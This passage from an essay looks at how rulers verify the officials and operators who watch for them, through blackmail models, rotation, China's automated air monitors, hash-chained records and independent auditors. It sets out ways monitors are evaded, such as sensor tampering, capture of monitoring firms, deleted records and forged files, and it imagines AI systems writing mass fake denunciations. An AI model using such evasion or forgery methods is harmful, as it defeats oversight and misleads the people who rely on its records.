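The emperor could also distort the secret reports himself by telling his correspondents what to find. In 1768 the Qianlong emperor heard that sorcerers were cutting off men's pigtails to steal their souls, and he used the memorials to press his governors for arrests. Philip Kuhn's *Soulstealers* (1990) describes how officials tortured beggars and monks into confessing and reported the confessions in letters that reached the emperor unopened. He called off the hunt only after his own councillors questioned the prisoners again and found the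 confessions unreliable.

A language model could read a thousand letters a day, more than an emperor could read in his evenings. But whoever runs the model could then control what the ruler learns from the letters. A faction could also use a model to write hundreds of denunciations of one minister in different styles, so that a private plot looks like widespread disgust. A locked box that only keyholders can use protects against this, and digital signatures do the same today. But signatures also expose the frightened subordinates whose letters the ruler most needs; one of Wang Lijun's two complaints about the Chongqing wiretaps, for example, was anonymous.

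In his report, Li Xi promises to punish false accusers severely and to clear the names of their victims. Such punishment would deter some forgers, but an official with friends in the inspectorate could also use it against a subordinate who told the truth.

### Secrets held over the security chief

Stalin held compromising material on his secret-police chiefs, covering conduct that ranged from drinking to murdering a superior. Hübert and Little add the threat of exposing such material to their model of the biased operator. Without that threat, the operator tells the truth only if his bias is no more than C/2.

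Take the operator with a bias of 0.4, whose system gives estimates of 0.2 and 0.8. After a low signal, the truth costs him 0.16 and a lie only 0.04, so he gains 0.12 by lying. Now suppose the ruler will release a damaging secret if he catches him. Let κ (kappa) be what its release would cost the operator, and ν (nu) the chance that it leaks anyway. An honest operator already faces the risk of a leak, so the threat gives him an extra reason to be honest worth only (1 − ν)κ. He tells the truth if that is at least 0.12. With a 10% chance of a leak, κ must be at least 0.13, and with a 50% chance it must be 0.24. In general he is honest when

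b ≤ C/2 + (1 − ν)κ/(2C).

A worse secret isn't always better for the ruler, because a competent man may refuse the job or demand more pay if the secret may leak whatever he does. Montesinos's videos show that such secrets can leak. Hübert and Little describe another difficulty. If everybody knows that the ruler appoints only men he can blackmail, the appointment itself ruins a man's reputation, and releasing the secret does him little further harm. The threat therefore works only if enough of the people the ruler hires have nothing to hide.

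The calculation also depends on the ruler eventually finding out what the operator's signal was, which he seldom does if he has already killed the suspect. Software could help, because if the system stores its original output, the ruler can compare it with what the operator told him. That would expose an operator who reported a low score as a high one, but not one who tampered with the data behind the score.

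AI weakens the threat in other ways. The operator of a system that finds compromising material will probably be the first to see any about himself, and can delete it. He may also find some about the ruler. If a genuine recording of him does come out, he can claim it is fake.

### Moving them on

A simpler precaution is to move officials before they form close local ties. Haile Selassie in Ethiopia, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Il personally controlled senior appointments and transferred commanders often, sometimes without warning. China's inspectorate uses a milder version. In 2025 it promoted exchanges of deputy discipline chiefs between cities and between counties. Li Xi's report presents these exchanges as a remedy for the difficulty of supervising people in a "society of acquaintances".

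Rotating officials wastes their knowledge. Greitens notes that Latin American police officers who came home from training in the United States often went to posts where they couldn't use it, because their rulers feared what they might do with better-run units. A newcomer also brings his own friends and enemies. Zhu and Zhang's study of new provincial secretaries in China suggests that moving officials around can start a purge as well as prevent one.

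Stalin removed his secret police chiefs Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov, both of whom he suspected of not carrying out his wishes. But a chief who has seen his predecessor removed has good reason to act against the ruler before he is removed too.

Rotating chiefs may protect a ruler less once software does much of the monitoring. A new chief can inherit his predecessor's thresholds, exemptions and database links, along with the only engineers who can explain them. But he also inherits the logs. He has a strong incentive to look in them for his predecessor's forgeries, and perhaps to report some that never happened.

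### Machines that bypass the official

China's air-quality monitors are good evidence that automatic measurement can stop officials from misleading their superiors. City governments used to report their own pollution figures, and the central government judged city leaders partly on them. From 2013 the central government had automatic stations built, which sent it the readings directly.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the air pollution levels that 654 stations reported just before and just after their cities switched to automatic monitoring. Cities switched on different days, and there was no reason for the air to get dirtier on exactly those days, so a sudden jump in the figures would show how much officials had been hiding. Reported levels of PM10, particles less than a hundredth of a millimetre across, rose by 35% at once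 and stayed higher.

Across the 123 cities with stations, recorded pollution rose by an average of 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, about 30% of the level after automation, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). The estimated change was positive in more than 70% of the cities, but it was clearly distinguishable from chance in only 33 cities. Residents seem to have believed the new figures, since they searched online more often for face masks and air filters.

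Officials then tampered with the sensors. In Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out when the readings looked suspiciously low. In Linfen, in Shanxi province, people blocked the inlets, sprayed the sensors with water, blew air at them with fans and switched the equipment off and on at night. Lin Yang (2026), in a *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, reports that this cut the readings by 30% to 50%. The authorities detained 16 people in 2018, and a former director went to prison for two years.

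Some of the 16 worked for the outside company that was supposed to keep local officials away from the equipment. The environment ministry had handed nearly all of its roughly 1,500 stations to six private firms in 2016. It chose and paid the firms itself, and gave each one cities scattered across several provinces so that none would get too close to local leaders.

*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that city governments still formed business ties with the firms monitoring their air pollution. After the reform, the chance that a city had given other business to the firm monitoring it rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. Only cities whose leaders were young enough for another promotion did this. Once a contract was signed, the firm's stations recorded a fall in pollution, but satellites did not. By a rough calculation, these deals undid between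 65% and 130% of the reform's gains in the cities concerned. Inspectors also took less action on air pollution against factories within 15 kilometres of a station.

Lin Yang doubts that all of this is collusion. A city might hire the firm for its own monitors because the firm's staff are already there. The satellite measure covers squares about 10 kilometres wide, so it would miss a real improvement at the station if the city had moved dirty businesses a few kilometres away. Even if firms would help a city cheat in return for a contract, the reform made cheating more expensive, because cities had previously been able to tamper without paying for one. The Linfen case shows that some firms' staff did take part, but not how many.

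Loyalty is harder to check than the amount of dust in the air. A satellite can measure dust without relying on anyone in the city, but no instrument measures whether a general would join a coup. A ruler can automate the collection of facts about the general, such as where his phone was and who paid his mortgage, but someone still has to decide what those facts mean. For example, accurate location data could show that two generals were in the same restaurant without showing whether they were plotting or just having lunch.

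The pollution officials' motive was also easy to guess, because they all wanted low numbers, whereas an operator wants high scores for some people and low ones for others. Automatic records are therefore more useful for testing a particular accusation than for producing a loyalty score. They may show that a general was in hospital on the night of a supposed meeting, but they can't establish that he is loyal.

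### Records that show when someone has changed them

Such an alibi proves little if the operator can edit the hospital's records, but engineers can make later edits detectable. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. A system can combine each new record with the previous fingerprint before calculating the next one, so that the latest fingerprint depends on every earlier record. If the ruler's office and two rival agencies each save the latest fingerprint every evening, nobody can later alter or insert an old record without causing a mismatch with the saved copies.

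Fingerprinting each record on entry would have exposed whoever put backdated files on the hard drive at Gölcük, but not the forged memo at Kayseri, which went into the system as a new document. A fingerprint proves only that a record hasn't changed since somebody entered it, so a record that was false from the start passes. Someone the operator doesn't control must also keep copies of the fingerprints, or the operator can change a record and recalculate its fingerprint.

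Gaps are harder to detect than alterations, but they can follow a pattern. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) looked for American air monitors that stopped sampling when the air was likely to be bad. One in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Tests of more than 1,300 monitors found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. An inspector could similarly check whether gaps in a general's location records fall on days when an alibi would have helped him. The inspector would need a source other than the operator to identify those days.

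Another possible check is for people outside the operator's agency to run their own software over the same files and list the officials on whom the two systems disagree most. The ruler's staff might be able to read that list in a day. The comparison would catch a skewed threshold, a hidden exemption or a summary that left out the hotel record, but not a forged record that both systems read or a search that the operator never made. If both systems used the same language model, they might also make the same mistakes.

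The ruler can have his staff recheck some of the operator's reports by hand. Suppose the operator has sent 200 reports and made up 3 of them to destroy particular generals. If the staff recheck 20 at random, they have only about a 27% chance of picking any of the three. If they instead recheck every report that would get a senior officer dismissed, they will check all three. They also need to check a random sample of people with clean reports, since comparing error rates by faction won't reveal a protected friend whom nobody investigated.

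### Who audits for a ruler who trusts no one

An auditor needs to be independent as well as competent. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) describes a two-year experiment in India that tested a way to make auditors more independent. Industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For plants in the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully than those the plants had chosen.

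China's ministry had also paid its monitors centrally, and the cities influenced them through other contracts. A ruler who hires a company to audit his loyalty system should therefore ask what else it sells, and to whom. Few companies could do the work, and most of them would like to sell software to the ministries they examine. If he forbids such sales, some may not bid. Fisman and colleagues suggest that the Chinese government may have avoided a similar ban for this reason.

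Having inspectors police each other doesn't solve the problem, because an outsider can't tell whether an inspectorate is removing its factional operators or one faction of inspectors is removing another. China's inspectors opened cases against 4,119 of their own staff in 2025 and detained 313, according to Li Xi's report, which uses the Chinese expression "darkness under the lamp" for wrongdoing close to the people who are meant to expose it. An earlier internal campaign looked for "double dealers" who were disloyal to the Party, the South China Morning Post reported.

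A ruler who can't read the system has to take an auditor's word for what an audit found, and he may then want someone to audit the auditor. He can't avoid this problem entirely, but he can demand findings he can check himself. He doesn't have to understand forensic software to see that a document dated 2003 uses a font from 2007, or that a general was abroad on the day he supposedly chaired a meeting. If an auditor reports only that the model is "98% fair", the ruler has to take that on trust. He would probably get more findings he can check from two auditors from rival factions, each rewarded for proving the other wrong.

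The accused have the most reason to look for such contradictions. The defendants and their families exposed contradictions in the Sledgehammer documents, and Fritsch's lawyer helped to find Captain Frisch. Showing a suspect his file takes fewer resources than any of the other checks, but it may reveal the ruler's informants. A real plotter would also learn how much the ruler knows and might strike first. The ruler can lower that risk by taking away a general's troops before showing him the evidence, but if the report is false, the faction behind it has then already got part of what it wanted, as happened with Fritsch.
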